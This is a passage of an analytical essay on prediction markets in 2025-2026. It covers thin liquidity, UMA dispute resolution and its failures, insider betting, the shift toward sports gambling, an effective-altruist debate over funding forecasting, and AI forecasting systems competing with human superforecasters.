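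On Polymarket, the chance that Anthropic would reach a valuation of $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. On Ventuals, a site that tracks the expected value of private companies, the contract on Anthropic fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two. Another market put the chance that the designation would survive in court at 28%. Alexander gave reasons why the damage might be small. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which would have cut it off from Amazon's and Microsoft's data centres. But most lawyers who commented thought the law covered only the contractors' military work. Alexander estimated that about 10% of Anthropic's business was at risk, and noted that Claude had just become the most popular app in Apple's store. He credited the markets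 with "a bold and counterintuitive stance" that he would not have considered otherwise.

Two weeks later the LessWrong user Eye You objected, in *PSA* (2026), that these prices came from markets with almost no liquidity. Eye You checked the offers on Polymarket and found that $59 would move the price from 90% to 75%, or $370 counting the offers on the other side. On Ventuals a single $40,000 sale would move the price by about 10%, so one person who sold on the news and bought back the next day could have caused the whole dip. A skilled trader who spotted the mistake might have made less than $2,000. Eye You made the same complaint about the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's comparison of Kalshi's and Polymarket's odds of the designation. On Kalshi the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was about 40 cents, so the displayed odds could jump by 20 points depending on which offer the last trader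 took.

Some replies to *PSA* defended small markets. One commenter pointed out that $500 would briefly push a Kalshi market on colonizing Mars to 85%, but holding it there for more than a few hours would probably cost millions. Another recalled a test on Manifold in which someone spent about $2 worth of play money to raise a market from 4% to 95%, and other users brought it back to 4% within 40 minutes. But that market had 78 traders, while the Manifold market Alexander cited had seen almost no activity for a week. Commenters also quoted Polymarket's own Brier scores, which average 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 in trading and 0.02 for those above $1 million. Both are good scores, but they depend on how hard the questions are, and a 3% price on the return of Jesus earns a nearly perfect 0.0009.

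Alexander turned out to be right about Anthropic. On 28 May the company announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, which met the market's condition for Yes (Anthropic, 2026). The courts ruled less favourably for Anthropic than the markets had suggested. In August a judge in California found one version of the supply chain risk designation illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel version by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

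None of this makes the March prices good evidence. Accrue's trading-site page *Anthropic $500B+ valuation in 2026?* recorded only about $32,000 in total volume for the valuation market. Alexander's points about the law and the company's customers would have supported the same conclusion without any market. A few hundred dollars could have produced the prices, but they made it look as though many informed people had independently agreed with him.

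### Prices that barely moved

The EA Forum post on democratic decline criticizes long-horizon markets more broadly. It follows nine questions about American democracy from October 2025 to March 2026, such as whether Trump would seek a third term and whether there would be a civil war. The median price moved by only 3 points, while, according to the post, political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch lowered their rating of American democracy from 67 to 53 out of 100. The post concludes that traders have no incentive to correct prices on distant events, and that readers should trust the experts instead.

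The comparison between the experts' rating of democracy and the market prices doesn't work, because the rating fell between November 2024 and April 2025, months before the post begins tracking the markets. The two numbers also measure different things. A rating of democracy should fall whenever democracy gets worse, but a probability should change only when events differ from what forecasters expected. If traders foresaw the decline in October, they had no reason to change their prices when it came. A flat price may therefore mean that they were right, or that nobody was paying attention. Telling which would require comparing old prices with what eventually happened.

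Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier betting site, and the same post cites their result as its strongest evidence. With more than 100 days to go, prices were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points, and bets on unlikely events were priced too high. But if that applies here, a market priced at 3% or 13% overstates the danger of a civil war. A commenter on the post noticed this contradiction, and also pointed out that locked-up money can't distort forecasts on Metaculus, where nobody bets money, and that Manifold long offered its users loans to offset the problem. Only one of the nine questions was on Polymarket.

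### How token holders settle disputes

A trader can predict an event correctly and still lose if the ruling goes the other way. Kalshi's staff decide how its markets end. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, and Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that anyone may propose or dispute an outcome. The usual steps, which Polymarket Guide's *How Do Markets Resolve?* and UMA's *Voting* describe, are these:

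1. Someone proposes an outcome and puts down a bond, usually $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by putting down an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward of about $5.
3. If the dispute goes to a vote, people who have staked the UMA cryptocurrency have 24 hours to submit encrypted votes. They reveal them over the next 24 hours.
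4. The majority's answer counts as correct. Anyone who voted differently, or failed to vote, loses 0.1% of their stake to those who voted with the majority.

These steps reward voters for guessing how the others will vote, not directly for telling the truth, as in a newspaper contest where readers win by picking the face that most other readers pick. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten why this usually works anyway. Voters who cannot see each other's votes need an answer that everyone will expect the others to choose, and the obvious one is what actually happened. The voters also own the currency, which will lose value if people stop trusting the rulings.

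Alexander wrote that the losing side has its cryptocurrency confiscated, but according to UMA the penalty is only a thousandth of the stake, so a voter with $100,000 in tokens would lose $100. That voter could have a much larger bet on the outcome. Votes are also weighted by tokens, and Polymarket Guide's *Solo Voting vs. Voting Pools* counts only about 330 voting addresses, the largest of which holds 5.61 million tokens. To win, an answer needs 5 million tokens behind it and more than 65% support, so the largest voter could meet the first requirement alone. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported that a lawsuit in July 2026 alleged that the process is open to manipulation.

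### The mineral deal and other disputes

The clearest failure came in March 2025, in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to give the US access to its minerals. Alexander described it in Astral Codex Ten, following an account by a trader called Domer. The two governments had seemed to agree in February, but the UMA voters decided that this fell short of a full agreement, and the deal soon collapsed. A group of Yes holders tried again in March, waiting until Polymarket's employees were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooding the discussion with arguments that the February agreement had counted after all. The vote began to shift toward Yes.

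Two minutes before the deadline, an employee announced that Polymarket considered the answer to be No. Such announcements are only advice, but voters nearly always follow them because they expect everyone else to. This one came too late for people to change their votes. Polymarket's representatives saw that Yes was winning and did not want to be on the losing side for the first time, so they changed their recommendation to Yes. The final vote was 99% for Yes, though Ukraine had signed nothing.

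Once voters expected Yes to win, the rules penalized anyone who still voted No. Polymarket can refund the losers when a ruling contradicts what the company intended, but it has done so less often over time, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*.

Alexander considered this the only real breakdown among the cases he had seen. Other disputes were about the wording of the question. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, who had vowed to avoid suits until the war ended, would wear one. He began appearing in jackets that some newspapers called suits and others did not, and the voters changed sides several times before they settled on No. Polymarket's market on an American invasion of Venezuela also resolved to No, even though American forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The rules required an offensive "intended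 to establish control" over Venezuelan territory, and a raid to seize one man arguably did not qualify. Traders who foresaw the attack and bet on Yes lost, and readers who took the price as the chance of any attack were misled because the market covered a narrower event.

The market on whether Russia would capture Myrnohrad, a small Ukrainian town, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. The price of Yes had correctly fallen almost to zero, but a few hours before the ruling someone changed the map to show the town in Russian hands. The market paid out on Yes, and the supposed advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed an employee. Better voting rules would not have helped, because the voters followed the source that the market named.

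In the same Astral Codex Ten column, Alexander argued that readers should ignore lurid examples and look at how often rulings go wrong. Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few bad rulings are to be expected. He also doubted that better wording could prevent every dispute, since nobody can anticipate every possible event.

This defence is fair for the site as a whole but weaker for the markets he cares about. Nobody disputes who won a football match, and many of the thousand are about as simple. Disputes are more likely over wars and treaties, where the words are vague and the sums can be enormous. In June 2026, traders in a $345 million market on peace with Iran could not agree whether an interim agreement was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

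### Insiders and people who can change the outcome

Alexander was equally relaxed about insider trading, which he called "bad for traders, but good for information-seekers". Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, a large bet raised Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado's odds from 4% to 73%. The bettor had apparently found a draft of the announcement on the committee's website. He won about $70,000 from people who knew less, while anyone watching the price learned the likely winner early. But if ordinary traders come to expect this, they may stop betting on questions that insiders can answer, leaving those markets as thin as the Anthropic one.

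Alexander's readers worried more about people who can decide the outcome. Lsusr, in *Prediction Markets are for Outcomes Beyond Our Control*, had illustrated the problem on LessWrong with a market on whether he would publish a blog post the next day. Suppose he would change his plans for $500. If the market is too small for anyone to make $500 from it, the price can be trusted as a forecast. If it is larger, he can buy whichever share is cheaper and then make that outcome happen. One commenter noted that the least likely outcome has the best odds, so the market pays people to do something surprising. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, demonstrated the problem as a joke in 2025 when he ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on him saying.

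The worry became more serious after someone staked $32,000 on Maduro's capture just before the secret raid. In the comments on Alexander's column, one reader put the winnings at more than $400,000 and feared that such sums could tempt officials to change their advice about a war, but admitted having no evidence that this had happened. Another replied that traders would allow for the danger, leaving less money for a corrupt official to win. The first reader answered that if traders raise the price of the surprising outcome enough to discourage the official, the price no longer accurately forecasts what an honest official would do, and if they don't, the temptation remains.

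For now, the size of the bets offers some protection against insider betting. Kalshi ran a market on whether a White House press briefing in January 2026 would last more than 65 minutes, and the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended it about half a minute short. Many people accused her of betting on it. Alan Cole, whom Alexander quoted, calculated that she could have won only about $4,000, which is very little to risk that job for. This reasoning is less reassuring for the Maduro bet, since $400,000 is more than most officials or soldiers earn in a year.

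## Manifest and the reassessment of 2026

Many of the people in these arguments meet each year at Manifest, a conference on forecasting and prediction markets that Manifold started in Berkeley in 2023. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, was a special guest that year, listed alongside Robin Hanson, Alexander and Kalshi's Tarek Mansour. Polymarket was a headline sponsor in 2025. By the 2026 conference, prediction markets had become a multi-billion-dollar industry with the US president's son as an adviser. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander wrote that he couldn't remember whether anyone at the conference had talked about this, because everybody was talking about AI systems that forecast.

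Economist Writing Every Day's *Woodstock for Nerds*, an attendee's account of an earlier Manifest, reports that Hanson thought the field's biggest problem was to find out why demand for prediction markets was so low. He had a similar concern in 2011, when his Cato Unbound essay *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* quoted an observation by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner that companies and governments spend staggering sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking them. Many people wanted to bet in 2026, but it was still unclear who wanted the forecasts that the markets produced.

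### "The Monkey's Paw Curls"

Alexander discussed this in his January 2026 column, named after a story about wishes that come true in a horrible way. He had wished for large, legal markets on important events, and trading had grown from millions of dollars a month to billions. But according to Astral Codex Ten, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Some of Polymarket's other trading was no more useful, such as the $686,000 bet on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Alexander attributed the gap between the two sites to regulation. US officials tolerated sports bets but disliked markets on wars, so Kalshi had concentrated on sports, while Polymarket, which operated offshore, could offer markets on geopolitics.

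The gambling has kept growing. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, put Kalshi's third-quarter trading at about $142 billion. About $68 billion of that was in parlays, bets that pay only if several events all happen.

Alexander accepted part of the blame. "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad", he wrote. In his defense, he said that nobody in 2021 would have expected a government to keep its restrictions on sports betting while letting prediction markets ignore them. That is fair, but his 2024 prediction that companies buying insurance would outweigh the gamblers has fared badly, since the gamblers multiplied after the law relaxed.

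Alexander still thought the prices on serious questions were good. During protests in Iran that month, several thousand people had put $6 million into a market that gave a 20% chance of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, losing power by the end of January. Alexander found the number helpful. But he had once claimed such numbers would revolutionize society, and he was puzzled that he didn't "feel revolutionized". He considered four explanations.

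One explanation was that people hadn't caught on, since articles about the protests never mentioned the market. This soon became less convincing, because by March the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* were quoting market odds in their coverage of the war with Iran. Another was that probabilities don't matter much. A diplomat might plan slightly differently at 20% than at 40%, but not enough for anyone else to notice. Or perhaps society had already improved, with fewer pundits insisting that the protests were certain to succeed or certain to fail. Alexander called this last explanation very optimistic and gave no evidence for it.

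The explanation he developed furthest was that the sites don't run markets on the right questions. He listed some questions that important disagreements depend on: whether the AI boom is a bubble, whether Trump will turn America into a dictatorship, and how much building more homes would lower rents. Polymarket's markets on which company will have the best AI come close to one of these, but in January none ran past the middle of the year, and the June market didn't offer Google as an option. These markets usually pay out according to a leaderboard based on users' votes. A company choosing a supplier, or a government planning for the next decade, would learn very little from them.

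Many of the missing questions are conditional, such as whether the economy would do better under one party than the other. The obvious method is to run one market on growth if the Democrats win and another on growth if the Republicans win, and to cancel the bets in whichever case doesn't happen. Alexander gave an example in which these markets understate the difference between the parties. Suppose growth would be 5% under Democrats and 2% under Republicans, or 10% and 7% if someone strikes oil, so Democrats are 3 points better either way. Suppose also that the chance of oil is 25%, and that oil would raise the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90% by making voters happier with the party in power. A Republican victory is then evidence of oil, so the markets would predict growth of 3.9% after a Republican win and 5.3% after a Democratic one, a gap of only 1.4 points.

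To fix this, Alexander proposed adding two more markets, which pay according to the prices of the first two on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, and the gap between the prices will be 3 points whichever way it went. Traders today should therefore expect prices of 6.25% for the Democrats and 3.25% for the Republicans, which correctly differ by 3 points. He conceded that facts still hidden on election eve could distort the answer. A more practical problem is that the new markets reward anyone who can move the prices in the old ones, as Polymarket's second market on Jesus's return did.

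### Buterin on who loses money

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, attributed the gambling to the markets' need for people who lose money and keep coming back. Skilled traders will work on a question only if they can win money from somebody. In a statement that Astral Codex Ten reprinted in March 2026, Buterin could think of only three groups who would keep trading at a loss.

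Naive traders lose money because their opinions are wrong. Buterin saw nothing immoral in taking their money, but a site that depends on their losses has a reason to attract more of them and to encourage bad opinions. He thought Polymarket and its rivals had become dependent on them in this way. Information buyers lose money on purpose by subsidizing a market, as Alexander wanted to do for his wedding and as Hanson had always hoped people would. But everybody can read the information that one person pays for, so most people will wait for someone else to pay.

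That left hedgers, who accept a small expected loss to reduce a risk. Buterin imagined someone who owns biotech shares and knows that the industry does better under the Purple Party. The shares will be worth between $80 and $120 if Purple wins, and between $60 and $100 if Yellow wins. A $10 bet on Yellow at even odds gains $10 if Yellow wins and loses $10 if Purple wins, so the total is between $70 and $110 either way. Buterin valued this reduction in risk at 58 cents, using a standard assumption about how much people dislike risk. The shareholder would gain from a bet priced up to 58 cents worse than fair, and the difference could pay skilled traders without anyone betting foolishly.

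The arithmetic is right, and it describes a much healthier business than sports betting. It also resembles Alexander's 2024 prediction about corporate insurance, and there is still little evidence for it. Hedging can also mislead people who read the prices as probabilities. If thousands of biotech investors buy Yellow for protection, they will push its price above its real chance of winning, and only traders with a lot of spare money can push it back.

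Stephen Grugett and Ian Philips of Manifold were nevertheless starting an exchange called MNX on this principle, with contracts on, for example, how high AI systems will score on an index of their abilities. They expected AI to make hedging far easier. For instance, the owner of a seaside hotel could have an AI estimate the risks of a hurricane, a tsunami and an oil spill and buy a little protection against each. Nobody would pay a person to do this work.

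### Who uses the forecasts

In an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2026), a software engineer counted the markets that might be useful to people other than the bettors. He had built Google's current internal prediction market and been chief technology officer at Metaculus. He started with about 194,000 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed categories such as sports, cryptocurrency prices and celebrities, and used AI tools to sort the rest by purpose. This left 6,797 markets.

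| Purpose | Markets | Volume | Where much of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Wars and other geopolitical risks |
| Following policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A government shutdown, the Federal Reserve chair, a TikTok ban |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | US interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (two thirds) |
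| Tracking AI | a few dozen | $25 million | Which company has the best model on a given date |

He thought only the risk markets had both traders and readers. He named energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries during the 2026 war with Iran, but gave no example of a firm that had acted on a price. His firmer evidence is that newspapers quote the odds, which shows only that readers see them. He thought the markets on news, policy and leaders' claims were accurate but largely ignored. As an example of a market that tested a leader's claim, he cited one from June 2025, when many Middle East experts dismissed Trump's talk of striking Iran's nuclear sites. Markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and it later emerged that seven bombers were already on their way.

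Even the risk markets rarely give the first warning, because a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders. When Kalshi opened in 2021, it ran weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended, and these averaged $8,000 in trading. In one, traders put the chance of German cases passing 35,000 at 3%. A week later, the Omicron variant arrived and cases passed that number. No hospital system or health agency seems to have used the prices. The author had learned of COVID in February 2020 from Metaculus, where forecasters did not bet money.

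Asterisk also tested whether more money brought more accuracy. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate. Among shorter ones, about three quarters of the sample, there was no significant relationship, much as Clinton and Huang had found for the last weeks of the 2024 campaign. Trading in the useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around that election and had fallen to $466 million by early 2026, even as the two sites grew enormously. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. The best argument for tolerating the gamblers was that they would move on to serious questions, and so far they haven't.

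The author concluded that the difficulty now is getting forecasts to the people who need them, and that chatbots will do this better than markets. He has an interest in that conclusion, since he runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. But Metaculus's record supports his first claim. It has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts for free over more than ten years, and he saw almost no effect on institutions. The writer Richard Hanania, another guest at the first Manifest, reached a similar view for different reasons. He no longer expects markets to transform the search for knowledge unless they offer prestige as well as money.

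### Whether to keep funding forecasting

In April 2026 a trader called Marcus argued on LessWrong and the EA Forum that effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He had been ranked first on Manifold for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, so he had good reason to want forecasting to look important. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), he put the movement's spending on forecasting at nearly $100 million. Donors to malaria charities can point to about 200,000 lives saved, but he could find no comparable case of a forecast that led to a demonstrably better decision.

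Marcus compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose admirers look for problems to solve with it. If forecasts were valuable, he argued, donors would hire forecasters or subsidize markets on important questions, but most of the money had gone to building websites and software. He suspected that forecasting survived because effective altruists enjoy it, and that someone who corrects a market from 57% to 53% feels they have improved the world's knowledge when they have mostly played a game.

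Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute and founded it with Tetlock and others, gave the fullest reply. He wrote that the institute's work had influenced AI companies' safety policies and reached senior US national security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. Marcus offered to sign a confidentiality agreement and observed that people seldom doubt the value of their own jobs. Rosenberg gave a modest public example, a forecasting tournament that had helped persuade a large grantmaker to fund better tests of AI. He agreed that forecasting had fallen far short of his hopes, and that typical superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress.

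Another LessWrong user described the kind of concrete decision Marcus had asked for. He had used markets on nuclear war to set the point at which people should evacuate Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where Manifest takes place, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Marcus found this interesting but didn't change his mind. A commenter pointed out that nobody can spend their winnings after a nuclear war that destroys the economy, so traders have little reason to bet on one. If a quarter of nuclear attacks would make money worthless, a true risk of 4% would trade at about 3%. An evacuation plan should allow for this, but the price is still of some use.

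One commenter defended prediction markets more generally, as a restraint on the media. The commenter recalled outlets giving Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016 and credited the markets with the more sensible figures since. But PredictIt had her at 83 cents and PredictWise at 91 in October 2016, while Nate Silver's model gave her only 68% the night before the vote.

The best reply to *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* was a comment on the EA Forum copy by a superforecaster at the charity Founders Pledge, who half agreed with Marcus. The commenter knew of no important institution that would act differently on 65% than on 63%, so money spent on slightly more precise forecasts was probably wasted. In the commenter's view, the benefit came from producing forecasts, which made people write clear questions, expose their disagreements and record what would change their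 minds. This argument is plausible and explains why a think tank might want a forecasting team. It barely supports Polymarket, which gives the public a price without the reasoning.

Nobody in the dispute thought Polymarket or Kalshi needed donations, but some thought the movement should worry about the harm they do. One EA Forum commenter called Kalshi a back door for deregulating sports gambling in every US state, and found it strange that people who campaign against tobacco and alcohol ignored betting. Another applied a rate of 10% to all suicides worldwide and guessed that gambling plays a part in 72,000 a year. This commenter cited published rates ranging from 4% in Victoria, Australia, to 19% in Hong Kong, so the total is very rough. Prediction markets would account for a small part of it, though a few better-informed decisions would not clearly outweigh even that part.

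Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, had closed its Forecasting Fund by the time Marcus published. The fund had given out $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving can still make forecasting grants from its other funds, where forecasting projects will have to compete with other proposals.

### The AI forecasters

Alexander had ended his January column with two ways forward. One was a real-money market with questions written by users, which he had been requesting since 2022. The other was to decide that the purpose of prediction markets had always been to provide AI forecasters with "the training data, the benchmarking arena, and the pot of money". AI systems could learn from thousands of settled questions, prove themselves against human traders and earn their developers a profit. On this view, nobody else would need to care if the markets then became casinos.

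At Manifest that summer, a founder whose company Astral Codex Ten identifies as Preseen told Alexander that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the story but didn't take it as proof that the AI forecast better than people. A skilled human might spend hours finding one mispriced market and win a few thousand dollars before the price corrected, while an AI can search hundreds of markets a week. The founder admitted that he couldn't repeat this because his system had already taken most of the easy money.

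Alexander also tried the systems on a question of his own, whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch let him use its system, which read 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance in five minutes, for $8. Preseen's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, but almost anyone could spend $8 to check a claim in a news story, whereas nobody would pay a team of superforecasters tens of thousands of dollars to do it.

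Alexander compared accuracy on a Metaculus scale where an average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Metaculus's professional forecasters scored 36. He estimated that the best specialized AI systems scored 31 and would catch up in about six months. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, people took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030.

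In September AI systems took the top two places, and AFP noted in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that none had won before. A forecast of 15% could still have been a good one, since things with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven. By the reasoning Alexander applied to Trump's victory, the win favours someone who had said 50% over someone who had said 15% by a little over three to one. That is some evidence, but luck has a large effect on a result based on fifty questions.

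Alexander had been cautious about the gap between 31 and 36. Several people in the field told him that the estimate behind the lower figure understated recent progress, and a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. He concluded that the two sides were too close to tell apart clearly, with bots perhaps very slightly better at finance and people at everything else. Metaculus's summer comparison of bots with professionals ended in a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

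Nobody knows yet whether AI will go much further. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had predicted that it would never meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting geopolitics, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. A tie is consistent with this. Alexander put the odds at 70 to 30 that AI would pull far ahead, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he tried to estimate how much that would improve forecasts. In two of his scenarios, AI surpasses the best human forecasters by as much as markets had surpassed simple statistics, or by as much as computers have surpassed people at chess. If a market stood at 50% for something that was going to happen, the first improvement would raise the price to 54% on average and the second to 62%. He admitted that these are guesses by analogy. The lower figure would disappoint anyone who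 agrees with the commenter from Founders Pledge.

By the summer Alexander no longer expected markets to disappear. If two people's AIs give different answers about whether a candidate would make a good president, he suggested, people could trust whichever AI wins money from the other, or use the price set by all the AI systems' bets. With hundreds of them working on every question for pennies, small markets would no longer be thinly traded, and users could finally create their own. But this works only for questions that a market can settle. When Alexander asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, which his own movement was working hard to bring about, FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. He accepted neither figure, arguing that the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved themselves. Those were mostly short questions with clear answers, about elections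 and wars in the coming months, which are also the easiest for Polymarket to list.
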